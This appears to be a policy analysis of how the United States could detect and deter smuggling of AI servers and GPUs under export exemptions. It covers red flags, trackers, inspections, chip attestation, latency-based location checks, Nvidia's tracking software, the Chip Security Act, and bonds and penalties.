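Better figures for some entries may become available. Malaysia's planned disclosures would improve the figures for chips imported, and BIS will receive monthly reports on shipments to American-owned recipients in the five newly controlled countries. Law firms disagree about who files these reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the duty to the recipient, while Morrison Foerster assigns it to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The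 parties should agree on who will file before shipping, or each may assume that the other is reporting.

### Which red flags each business can see

The companies handling a shipment may notice a problem long before it appears in any statistics. On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven red flags. BIS doesn't say which businesses can observe each flag, but the documents each business normally handles give a good indication. The table combines related flags.

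| Red flag | Freight forwarder | Distributor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or buys far more since | Only from its own shipments | Yes, from sales records and questions | Sees payments, often without the goods |
| Home address given for a large order | Yes, if it is the delivery address | Yes | Yes, if the buyer is a client |
| Little online presence, or a website that differs suspiciously between languages | Yes, if it looks | Yes | Yes, if it looks |
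| Final delivery or installation address unknown | Sees delivery address only | Yes, by asking | Only with trade or loan documents |
| Headquarters or ultimate parent undisclosed | Rarely | Yes, by asking | Often, from ownership checks on its client |
| Ultimate consignee is a forwarder, mail center or other unlikely user | Yes, on the waybill | Yes, on the order | Only with trade documents |
| Address matches or resembles that of a listed party | Yes | Yes | Yes, for parties named in its files |
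| End user's address is a virtual office, law office or shipping company | Yes, if it delivers there | Yes | Yes, if the end user is a client |
| Purchaser's address is in a country that requires a license | Yes, if the papers name the purchaser | Yes | Yes |
| Data center can't confirm enough power, cooling or space | No | Yes, by asking | Yes, if it finances the site |
| Cloud provider can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China | No | Yes, by asking | Possibly, if it lends to the provider |

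For transit, the most useful red flag is a forwarder listed as the ultimate consignee. A forwarder in Singapore is a normal intermediate consignee for servers going to Jakarta, but it has no obvious use for a hundred servers itself. The carrier can see this problem in the papers without knowing anything about chips. The exporter should ask for the real user and the installation address, and correct the papers before the goods leave.

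The two flags about purchase history are much less selective. Most cloud companies founded during the AI boom bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and older customers have often bought far more since then, so together the flags could cover much of the legitimate market. A distributor should treat them as a reason to look at the other evidence rather than to refuse the order.

Shared addresses also need judgment, because a match can flag a company with no connection to a blacklisted one. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on November 23, 2026, according to Head Topics. Alibaba disputes Apex's designation. Other tenants in a data center that either company uses could now raise the address flag.

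The flag about purchasers' locations predates the November 2026 rule, so a checklist copied from the guidance will omit the five newly controlled countries. Banks and forwarders that screen by country need to add them.

The distributor can observe most of the flags because it can refuse to sell until the customer answers its questions. BIS recommends asking customers who the end user is, where the chips will be installed, and whether the customer will use, stock or resell them. For data centers, it recommends getting a written statement that the site can run the servers, and either a visit or an independent audit. The supplier should choose the auditor itself, as the allegations about a "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case suggest.

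Hsu's case shows how evidence of diversion can be split among several companies. According to The Wire China, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024, and Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States. A logistics company collected the goods in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo had Hsu's statement, the logistics company knew the route, and the banks that handled the scheme's payments could see money arriving from China. None of these facts alone proved smuggling, but the route to Hong Kong conflicted with Hsu's statement that the chips would be used in the United States.

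The guidance doesn't require companies to share these records with one another. It also has no flag for a server that fails to return from a repair or trade fair, and its list of information to collect omits serial numbers and return dates. A company using TMP should record both in its own file, along with the name of an employee who will check them when the server is due back.

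## Checking the chips themselves

A company that records serial numbers and return dates knows where each server should be. To confirm that a server is there, someone has to examine the crate, the machine or the chip. The first possible check is a seal or tracker on the crate, followed by an inspection at the port, a visit to the site and, once the server is running, a signal from the chip.

### Seals and trackers

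A seal is a numbered bolt, cable or strip that breaks when someone opens a crate or container. If it arrives intact and its number matches the shipping papers, the crate probably stayed closed on the way. The seal doesn't prove what was in the crate when it was sealed, so a smuggler can seal in dummy servers as easily as real ones. Seals typically cost a few dollars each, but it costs more to have someone independent watch the packing, list the GPU serial numbers and check the seal at the other end.

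A tracker reports its position during the journey, while the chips are off. Disposable models typically cost tens of dollars. A tracker can reveal a detour within hours, but it shows only where the tracker itself went. Someone who finds it can leave it in a Singapore warehouse and send the servers on to Shenzhen.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. One 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Some resellers knew to look for them, and Reuters' sources had seen images of people removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Hidden trackers are useful for investigating a suspicious shipment, but less useful as a routine condition of an exemption, because every smuggler would know about them.

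### Inspection at the port

Customs officers can open a crate when it leaves a country, changes planes or arrives. An X-ray can show that a box contains large circuit boards, but officers usually have to open it and read a part number to tell an H100 from a weaker GPU. Inspection works well against false descriptions, such as the "electronic components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport that turned out to be 30 AI servers. It proves what was in the crate at that port on that day. The trader usually pays for the unpacking, and the shipment may miss its flight.

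For a temporary export, officers learn much more from two inspections than from one. US exporters can ask US Customs and Border Protection to examine goods before departure and register them on a certificate, Form 4455, which helps show that they aren't new imports when they return. If the officer listed every GPU's serial number, the government would have a record to compare with the returning chips, which TMP doesn't otherwise provide. But the form is meant for settling duty, and most data-center servers enter the United States duty-free, so their exporters have little reason to use it.

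### End-use checks

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, officers look into the buyer before BIS decides on a license application. In a post-shipment verification, they look for the goods after delivery. A shipment under a license exception requires no license application, so only a post-shipment verification can catch a problem with it.

BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, on controlled goods of every kind, and had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Those numbers may have changed since. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect even this would leave the bureau short of resources.

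Visits are expensive because they take up officers' time. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that each additional BIS employee would cost $240,000 a year. A check that takes one officer a week would therefore cost about $4,600 before travel.

#### Goods in transit or on temporary export

BIS has the authority to check goods in transit or on temporary export, but its published totals don't show how often it does so, if ever. Short stays make these checks difficult. A server may spend two hours at Incheon or a week at a trade fair, and an officer who has to arrange a visit through the host government will probably arrive too late. A server sent from the United States for testing or repair is easier to check, because it appears in the export filings and can stay abroad for up to a year.

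Host governments can also delay a check. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Being on the Unverified List already ends a company's access to every license exception, so a workshop that relies on them has a strong reason to want the check to happen.

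#### What inspectors need before they arrive

To confirm that the right chips are present, an inspector needs a list of which chips should be there. BIS's license applications and export filings record shipments over time rather than current stock, and its general recordkeeping rule doesn't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS does require these logs, along with reports every six months, from data centers in its Validated End User program, which preapproves certain customers. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people showing them around, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. These precautions respond to the Supermicro indictment, which alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

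*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a blogger with no legal background, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence. The argument also holds for missing chips, since a company with enough warning can borrow servers to fill the gaps.

#### Video inspections and return requests

BIS could save travel costs by inspecting over live video. Staff at the site would carry a camera through the building while an auditor told them which racks to open and gave them a code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to fake the inspection with recorded or AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than an in-person visit.

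They also propose asking owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China first. The receiving office would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a swapped label.

The disruption to data centers should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year, so data centers already have procedures for removing chips. A return request would also work for a long repair. BIS could ask the workshop in Penang for one of the modules it claimed to have scrapped, which the workshop couldn't send if it had sold it.

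### How many servers to check

Inspectors can check a large data center by examining a random sample of its servers. Suppose someone has replaced 5 percent of 1,000 servers with dummies, and an inspector picks 60 servers at random. Each pick has about a 95 percent chance of landing on a real server, so the chance that all 60 miss the dummies is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. The inspector therefore has roughly a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. The exact figure is slightly higher because the inspector won't pick the same server twice.

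| Servers replaced out of 1,000 | Chance that 60 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 57 |
| 20 | 71% | 138 |
| 10 | 46% | 258 |
| 1 | 6% | 950 |

Sampling detects large thefts well but often misses small ones, and it saves little work on the small shipments that typically travel under TMP. If a workshop swapped three of the 40 GPU modules it returned, a random check of ten would miss all three about 41 percent of the time, so the owner should check all 40.

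The calculation assumes that an inspector who looks at a dummy recognizes it. If the dummies carry genuine labels and the inspector reads only labels, checking all 1,000 servers would expose none of them. If the inspector recognized one in ten of the dummies checked, 60 checks would have about a 26 percent chance of exposing the scheme.

#### Reading the chip's identity

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity, a process called attestation. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Neither a dummy nor a different chip relabeled with the original's sticker can produce the original chip's signature. Because the test identifies each GPU separately, it can also detect replaced GPUs in a genuine chassis.

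Attestation takes longer than reading a label because the server has to be running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation for confirmation. The inspector should also disconnect the server from the outside network. Otherwise, a dummy could forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen and return that chip's response.

The method depends on the key remaining secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites research on extracting secrets from chips with lasers, and other research on recognizing individual GPUs by their error patterns. Such a physical fingerprint could supplement the stored key.

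### Locating a chip by its response time

Attestation over a network can show roughly where a chip is, as well as which chip it is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 km between the server and the chip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

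The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance its reply time allows, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip.

Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Hanoi, about 140 km from the nearest part of the Chinese border, and the city has a landmark server. A reply in one millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark, so it can't be in China. A reply in four milliseconds puts it within 400 km, which includes the Chinese city of Nanning, about 320 km away. The slower reply can't rule out Nanning, though it doesn't suggest that the chip is there. The owner could repeat the test or improve the connection, and if the reply were still too slow, BIS would need a closer landmark or a visit.

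#### Accuracy and the placement of landmarks

Researchers disagree about how useful the method is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as relatively imprecise and estimates that it would take two to four years to develop. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high and expect it could be in use within about a year. They report that a basic version already works on Nvidia's H100. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a method that can't identify a building can still show that a chip in Johor isn't in Shenzhen.

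Combining several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one approach that uses each landmark's past response times to find the chip's most likely position, and another that calculates how far the chip could be from its claimed position in each direction. The first is more precise but depends on the network behaving as it did before. The second is safer for enforcement because the maximum distance is harder to fake.

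A smuggler can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply. To make it seem closer, the smuggler could use dark fiber, spare cable that a company can lease for itself, which can fool a system calibrated to slower internet routes. Dark fiber doesn't defeat the limit of 100 km per millisecond of round trip, because that limit already assumes a straight cable with no delays. However, microwave links and hollow-core fiber carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip. In Hanoi, the reply would then have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds instead of 1.4 to rule out China.

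The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of them near places with a high risk of diversion. They put the cost at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' firmware. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 42 AI servers at $300,000 each.

#### Privacy and security

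A cloud company may not want its supplier, or the US government, to know where its servers are. The method is imprecise, which gives the company some protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes a secure processor that would measure its own location and report only that it was in an allowed area. This would need stronger hardware than current chips have. The proposal would also better protect the identity key. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a computer in Hanoi and use that computer to respond to location checks in place of a chip in China.

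Customers also worry that a location feature could give attackers a way in, or let the US government switch off their chips. The location check needs only a signed reply, not the ability to disable anything. But any new outside connection can contain flaws, and data center operators who isolate their servers from the internet for security would have to open one, so they might reasonably prefer inspections.

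### What a powered-off chip can't prove

A chip in a crate is powered off, so it can't respond to a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their method can't detect diversion during transit and provides little information about chips in warehouses. The method can't locate a server shipped from Dallas to Osaka from the time someone unplugs it until someone installs it, including during its stop at Incheon. At most, it can confirm that the chip arrived by a deadline.

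BIS could set such a deadline by requiring a first check-in. The exporter would register each chip's identity before shipment, and the recipient would have to connect the chip to a landmark within, say, 30 days. For a temporary export, a second check-in after the return would show that the original GPUs had come back and not just the chassis. BIS could write this requirement into an individual license, but it would have to amend the exception to apply it to everyone using TMP or RPL.

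A missed deadline would often have an innocent explanation. Data centers sometimes wait months for power or cooling, and a distributor may hold stock. Suppose smugglers divert 20 of 1,000 servers and 10 percent of the other 980 are late. Then 118 servers would miss their check-ins, 98 of them for innocent reasons. BIS couldn't treat a missed check-in as proof of smuggling, but it would have 118 servers to ask about instead of 1,000. A photograph of the crate or a video call could resolve many of these cases.

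A chip can still be moved after a successful check-in. A smuggler could install a server in Malaysia for a day, complete the check-in and then send the server to China. BIS would need repeated check-ins to detect the move, and even those wouldn't reveal it until the next one was due.

Repairs are the hardest case because a GPU sent to a workshop is often broken and may be unable to respond to a remote check. Some of the 40 modules in Penang might not have been able to check in on arrival. The 37 that came back could have checked in from Texas, and attestation would have exposed any that the workshop had swapped. The three it claimed to have scrapped would have sent no response whether someone had crushed them or was running them offline in Shenzhen, so an inspector still needs to see the remains of scrapped chips.

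### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced software in December 2025 that can report where its GPUs are running. Customers install the software on their servers, where it collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The software, later named Fleet Intelligence, can't disable a GPU. Jacobs considered it a weak defense against smuggling at launch because customers could decline to use it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

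Nvidia has since made it harder to decline the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region had to enroll to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs, known as "neoclouds". According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also physically check chips after delivery. Nvidia hasn't announced penalties for companies that refuse.

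The software supports three generations of chips but uses cryptographic attestation only on the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It therefore gives weaker evidence about the H100 and H200, the models in many of the smuggling cases. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or how it will verify locations during government audits. Because the requirement depends on the type of customer rather than the shipment, it may not cover a repair workshop or trade-fair exhibitor.

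### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The original bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. By July 2025, a revised text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted audits and company certifications as alternatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Senator Tom Cotton as the lead sponsor of the Senate version.

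In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Commerce could choose among:

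- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks using landmark servers;
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that a chip hasn't reached a destination of concern.

The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, a kill switch, or a feature that blocks use outside a set area. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and the amendment's other conditions were met. It could also, but wouldn't have to, keep a record of every chip's location and user. Rehman argues that this record should be mandatory. For temporary exports, it would give inspectors the list they need.

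The June text makes no exception for temporary exports or repairs, but some of its methods work poorly for them. An audit at the end user's approved destination won't find a server that is away at a repair shop, and a location check won't find a broken GPU. The amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't cover a foreign server crossing the country under bond.

CBO expects the bill to require ten more BIS employees and cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. For companies, it counts only the cost of supplying information when Commerce asks for it, because it doesn't treat license conditions as a mandate on the private sector.

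#### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is therefore one side's recollection, though Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software makes it more credible. The method is still untested against determined smugglers.

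Nvidia also argued in October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports this argument and a September finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location signals were the cheapest of the bill's options. If the checks cost as little as Avellar and Grunewald estimate, even modest smuggling could justify them. Nvidia's objection is stronger against frequent physical audits of every customer.

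#### Status in December 2026

The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defense bill. People familiar with the talks said Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed and described the changes to its text as minimal. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the defense bill in December, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

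## Designing an exemption that can be checked

Nobody can check an exporter's promise on the day it is made, but a rule can make it checkable later by requiring one record that day and another afterward, and by assigning someone to compare them. TMP and RPL mostly lack these requirements. Someone drafting a better exemption for AI servers has nine main options and can combine several.

| Choice | What it prevents | Cost to lawful trade | Who checks |
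|---|---|---|---|
| Close some routes | Goods disappearing in a high-risk transit country | Longer journeys and fewer flights | Carriers and customs, from the air waybill |
| Narrow the purpose | Sales and loans disguised as tests or repairs | Some trips need a license | BIS, from contracts and repair orders |
| Require advance notice | Shipments that BIS never hears about | Little, unless the shipper has to wait for an answer | BIS |
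| List serial numbers | Return of different chips | Staff time to open servers and record GPUs | Customs or an independent inspector |
| Set a time limit | Long use by an unauthorized user | Missed deadlines when spare parts arrive late | BIS, from a list of due dates |
| Demand proof of arrival or return | Goods that stay away without anyone noticing | Paperwork, and disputes over lost documents | The agency that receives the proof |
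| Require a bond | Profit from failing to return the goods | Surety fees and collateral | The agency that holds the bond |
| Cap quantities | Moving a whole computing cluster under one claim | Large jobs need a license | BIS, by adding up open shipments |
| Admit only approved firms | Use by shell companies and unknown workshops | Waiting for approval, which is hardest on new firms | BIS before approval, inspectors afterward |

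### Closing a route

In 2023, the European Union stopped exporters from sending dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, across Russia to customers in Central Asia. It had already banned exports of these goods to Russia itself. In May 2023, the Financial Times reported that, according to trade records, only about half of some $2 billion in dual-use goods shipped from the EU to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia had arrived. Differences in how countries count goods could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The three countries share a customs union with Russia, so a trader who got goods into Russia had little reason to take them further.

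On February 25, 2023, the EU banned the transit through Russia of listed dual-use goods exported from the EU. On June 23, it extended the ban to other technology that could help Russia's military, as well as aviation goods and jet fuel.

The ban simplified enforcement at the border. Before it, an officer in Latvia had to judge whether a truck would drive on to Kazakhstan. Afterward, the officer could stop the truck because a listed product was about to enter Russia. Lawful exporters, however, had to use longer routes, such as the one across the Caspian Sea.

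Trade data from the following months suggest that buyers found other ways to get the goods. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion worth of goods important to its weapons production between January and October 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the full-scale invasion. That total includes goods from China and elsewhere, so it doesn't isolate the transit ban's effect. A better test would be whether the gap between EU exports and Central Asian imports closed. In addition to the ban, the EU gave itself the power in June 2023 to restrict sales to third countries that help goods reach Russia, and that December it began requiring exporters of certain goods to prohibit resale to Russia in their contracts.

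The comparison with AI chips works best for Hong Kong and mainland China, which lie on routes to lawful customers and also have buyers for diverted chips. BIS could bar anyone using TMP or RPL from sending a server through either place. This would disrupt shipping less than the EU's ban, because shippers can easily route a server from Taipei to Jakarta through another airport.

The comparison is much weaker for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A transit ban there wouldn't have affected most of the prosecuted shipments, because their paperwork named a buyer in Southeast Asia.

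### Narrowing the purpose and the users

TMP (a)(6) doesn't define what counts as a test. A drafter could fix this without hiring inspectors by requiring a written plan that names the laboratory, sets an end date and bars customers' workloads. TMP already has a similar condition for beta-test software, which outside users try before its release. The tester must sign BIS's statement that it will use the software only for testing and won't rent, sell or pass it on. A laboratory receiving a server could sign the same statement about the server.

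For repairs, the exporter could file a fault report for each GPU. In many countries, RPL also allows a supplier to replace a defective unit only if it charges nothing beyond transport and labor. A smuggler posing as a warranty customer would therefore need to hide the payment for the server.

Limiting the exemption to approved firms would go further, because BIS would check each user before the first shipment. It could approve workshops that record every GPU and accept unannounced visits. But approving firms takes time. In April 2026, four days before a deadline tied to its list of approved chip designers, BIS (2026) moved the deadline to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process their applications.

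Approval can also lose its value when policy changes. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, updated a program that preapproved data centers. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed it. A workshop asked to pay for better security would want some assurance that its approval would last.

### The firearms exemption as a model

BIS already combines several of these conditions in TMP paragraph (b)(5), which covers firearms temporarily in the United States. On arrival, the importer tells CBP that the firearms will leave under this exception and provides a list of each one's make, model, caliber, serial number and value. For a trade show or test, the importer also provides the invitation or registration and a letter explaining how it will keep the firearms under effective control. When the firearms leave, the exporter must give CBP the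 same list.

A shipment can contain no more than 75 guns, which can stay for up to a year. The paragraph excludes guns on their way to a Group D:5 country and most guns from those countries or several former Soviet states. A matching paragraph in RPL covers guns imported for repair. These can stay only as long as the repair takes, up to a year, and the importer must give CBP the workshop's name and contact details.

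CBP therefore has two records of the same numbered items, one from the start of the visit and one from the end. The paragraph doesn't require officers to open the cases and read the numbers, so someone still has to decide how often they should.

#### Which journeys it would cover

For AI servers, this model would work best on round trips from the United States. CBP would receive the list when the server left and again when it came back. The Texas company would have listed 40 GPU modules when it shipped them to Penang. When 37 returned, CBP would have seen that day which three serial numbers were missing.

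The model is less useful for foreign servers brought temporarily into the United States. Matching lists would show that the same GPUs left the country, but not that they returned to the country they came from. For the Osaka company's loan to a customer in Riyadh, CBP would never receive the lists, because the server doesn't cross an American border. BIS would have to require the owner to send the lists directly, or arrange for Japanese customs to collect them.

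#### Serial numbers and replaced parts

A gun's serial number is on its frame or receiver, and removing or altering it is a federal crime. An AI server would need a separate entry for each GPU. Because a smuggler can move labels, BIS could also require an electronic identity check of each working GPU after it returns.

Repairs also complicate checks because a workshop may lawfully replace a GPU. The return list should then include the old GPU's location and show the new serial number beside the old one.

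#### Counting computing power instead of boxes

A limit of 75 makes sense for guns but not for servers. Seventy-five eight-GPU servers at $300,000 each are worth $22.5 million and contain 600 GPUs. Seventy-five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks contain 5,400.

A cap on TPP avoids this problem. At about 128,000 TPP per H100 server, a cap of 1 million TPP would allow seven servers. The cap should apply to everything an exporter has abroad under the exemption at one time, because a smuggler could get around a per-shipment cap by making more shipments.

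#### A shorter time limit

A dishonest borrower could run an AI server in Shenzhen for ten months and send it home before the one-year deadline with every serial number in place. If each GPU could earn $2 an hour in rent, an eight-GPU server would earn $384 a day, or about $115,000 in 300 days.

If the limit were 60 days, the same scheme would earn at most about $23,000, before the cost of moving the server twice. But 60 days would be too short for some repairs. BIS could instead follow its beta-test rule, under which the tester must return or destroy the software within 30 days of the end of the test. For a repair, the time limit would start when the workshop finished the work, with an outer limit of perhaps six months and extensions for parts that are out of stock.

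### Notice without a waiting period

The firearms model needs advance notice for shipments between foreign countries. BIS already requires such notice under License Exception NAC, which covers certain less powerful chips. The exporter notifies BIS and waits for confirmation before using the exception. BIS has 25 days to process the notice, not counting days lost to a government shutdown or a computer failure lasting several days.

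This would make repairs expensive. An eight-GPU server that rents for $384 a day would lose $9,600 in rent over a 25-day wait. Malaysia's 30-day notice rule would cause a similar delay.

A notice that lets the server leave immediately would take the owner a few minutes to file. BIS would receive the serial numbers, flight, workshop and expected return date in searchable form. It could not approve each trip in advance, but it could pick out suspicious ones and would know when every server was due back. BIS could try this with the largest users first, because section 740.2(c) already lets it demand notices from individual exporters.

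### Proof of return and bonds

A due date is useful only if missing it triggers a follow-up. The owner could have to send proof of return, and BIS could automatically open a case if none arrived by the due date. For goods in transit, the equivalent would be proof of arrival at the declared destination.

During the Cold War, Western governments used delivery verification certificates, which the importing country's customs service issued as proof that goods had arrived. For AI servers, the certificate should list GPU serial numbers, and a first location check-in could confirm the delivery once the recipient had installed the server.

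A bond gives the owner a financial reason to produce the proof. CBP's bonds for temporary imports are too small for this, since they can be as low as about $1,300 for a $300,000 server. TMP doesn't require any bond for a server leaving the United States.

#### Why the size of the bond matters

The following figures are illustrative, although there is some evidence for the resale premium. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia B200 servers were selling in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States.

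| Assumption for one server | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lawful value | $300,000 |
| Price in Shenzhen | $450,000 |
| Gain from diversion | $150,000 |
| Penalty if caught | $600,000 |
| Chance that BIS detects the diversion | 5% |

An owner who diverts the server gains $150,000 and faces a 5 percent chance of a $600,000 penalty, which is an expected penalty of $30,000. The average profit is $120,000. To remove that profit, BIS would have to raise the chance of detection to 25 percent or the penalty to $3 million.

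Now suppose the owner posts a $150,000 bond and loses it unless BIS receives proof that the server returned. Diverting the server then costs the owner the whole bond, even if BIS never finds out where the server went. Losing the bond cancels the gain from diversion, and the small risk of a penalty brings the expected loss to $30,000. Unlike a penalty, which requires the government to prove that the server wasn't returned, the bond puts the burden of proof on the owner.

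The owner can get around the bond with false proof. Suppose it spends $10,000 on a dummy server with the right labels, and inspectors recognize one in ten dummies. If they recognize this one, the owner loses the bond and pays the penalty.

| Scheme | Expected cost to the owner | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| $1,300 bond, no proof of return | $31,300 | $118,700 |
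| $150,000 bond, no proof of return | $180,000 | −$30,000 |
| $150,000 bond, false proof caught 10% of the time | $85,000 | $65,000 |
| $150,000 bond, false proof caught 50% of the time | $385,000 | −$235,000 |

The last two rows assume that BIS could catch the owner only through the inspection. At a 10 percent detection rate, the bond would have to be about $800,000 to remove the profit, which few lawful owners could accept. At 50 percent, the penalty alone would remove the profit, provided the government could collect it. It is therefore better to spend money on checking the returned GPUs than to keep raising the bond.

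#### What a bond can't do

A bond also does little to stop theft by anyone other than the company that posted it. If the workshop in Penang sells the Texas company's GPUs, the workshop keeps the proceeds and the Texas company loses the bond. The bond does give the Texas company a reason to choose the workshop carefully and make it liable for the loss in the repair contract.

A bond also doesn't deter a borrower who uses the server in China and returns it on time. Deterring that use requires a short time limit or a check while the server is abroad.

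The bond would also need regular adjustment. If the November rule limits remote access as BIS (2026) intends, Chinese buyers may pay more for smuggled servers, and a bond based on today's premium would then be too small.

For lawful owners, the main cost is the fee charged by the surety, the company that guarantees payment. At an assumed annual rate of 2 percent, a $150,000 bond costs $3,000 a year. A small company may also have to put up collateral. BIS could limit the burden by releasing the bond one GPU at a time, so that three scrapped GPUs don't tie up the money for the other 37.

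### Penalties, recalls and rewards

The $600,000 penalty in the example is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 (the 2025 figure), whichever is greater. It generally doesn't have to show that the company meant to break the law. A willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also ban a violator from exporting.

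These penalties are large compared with the profit on one server, but a shell company in Hong Kong may have no assets to pay them, and its owner may never enter the United States. With a bond, the government already holds the money, or has a guarantee from a surety it can sue, before the server leaves.

#### Stopping a shipment on its way

BIS can stop or recall a shipment under Section 740.2(b), which also lets it suspend or revoke any license exception, in whole or in part, without notice. To recall a server flying from Dallas to Penang, BIS needs to know the flight and air waybill number within about a day, so a notice at the end of the month would be too late.

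BIS's power to recall shipments is weaker abroad. An airline that flies to the United States has good reason to follow a BIS order, but an airport cargo handler in another country may need an instruction from its own government. Once the server reaches the workshop, it is no longer en route, so BIS has to rely on an end-use check or local authorities.

#### Paying people who report diversion

A technician at a workshop may know about a swapped GPU long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report such violations. A person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). On a $600,000 fine, that would be $60,000 to $180,000.

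The bill would give BIS 120 days from enactment to set up a secure reporting platform, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would prohibit employers from dismissing or harassing workers who lawfully report violations. Fines would pay for the program, so it would need no new appropriation.

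The rewards could increase the chance of detection, but their value depends on collecting a fine. An informant who exposes a bankrupt shell company might get nothing. A forfeited bond might not count as a fine, so if bonds are meant to fund rewards, the law should say so.

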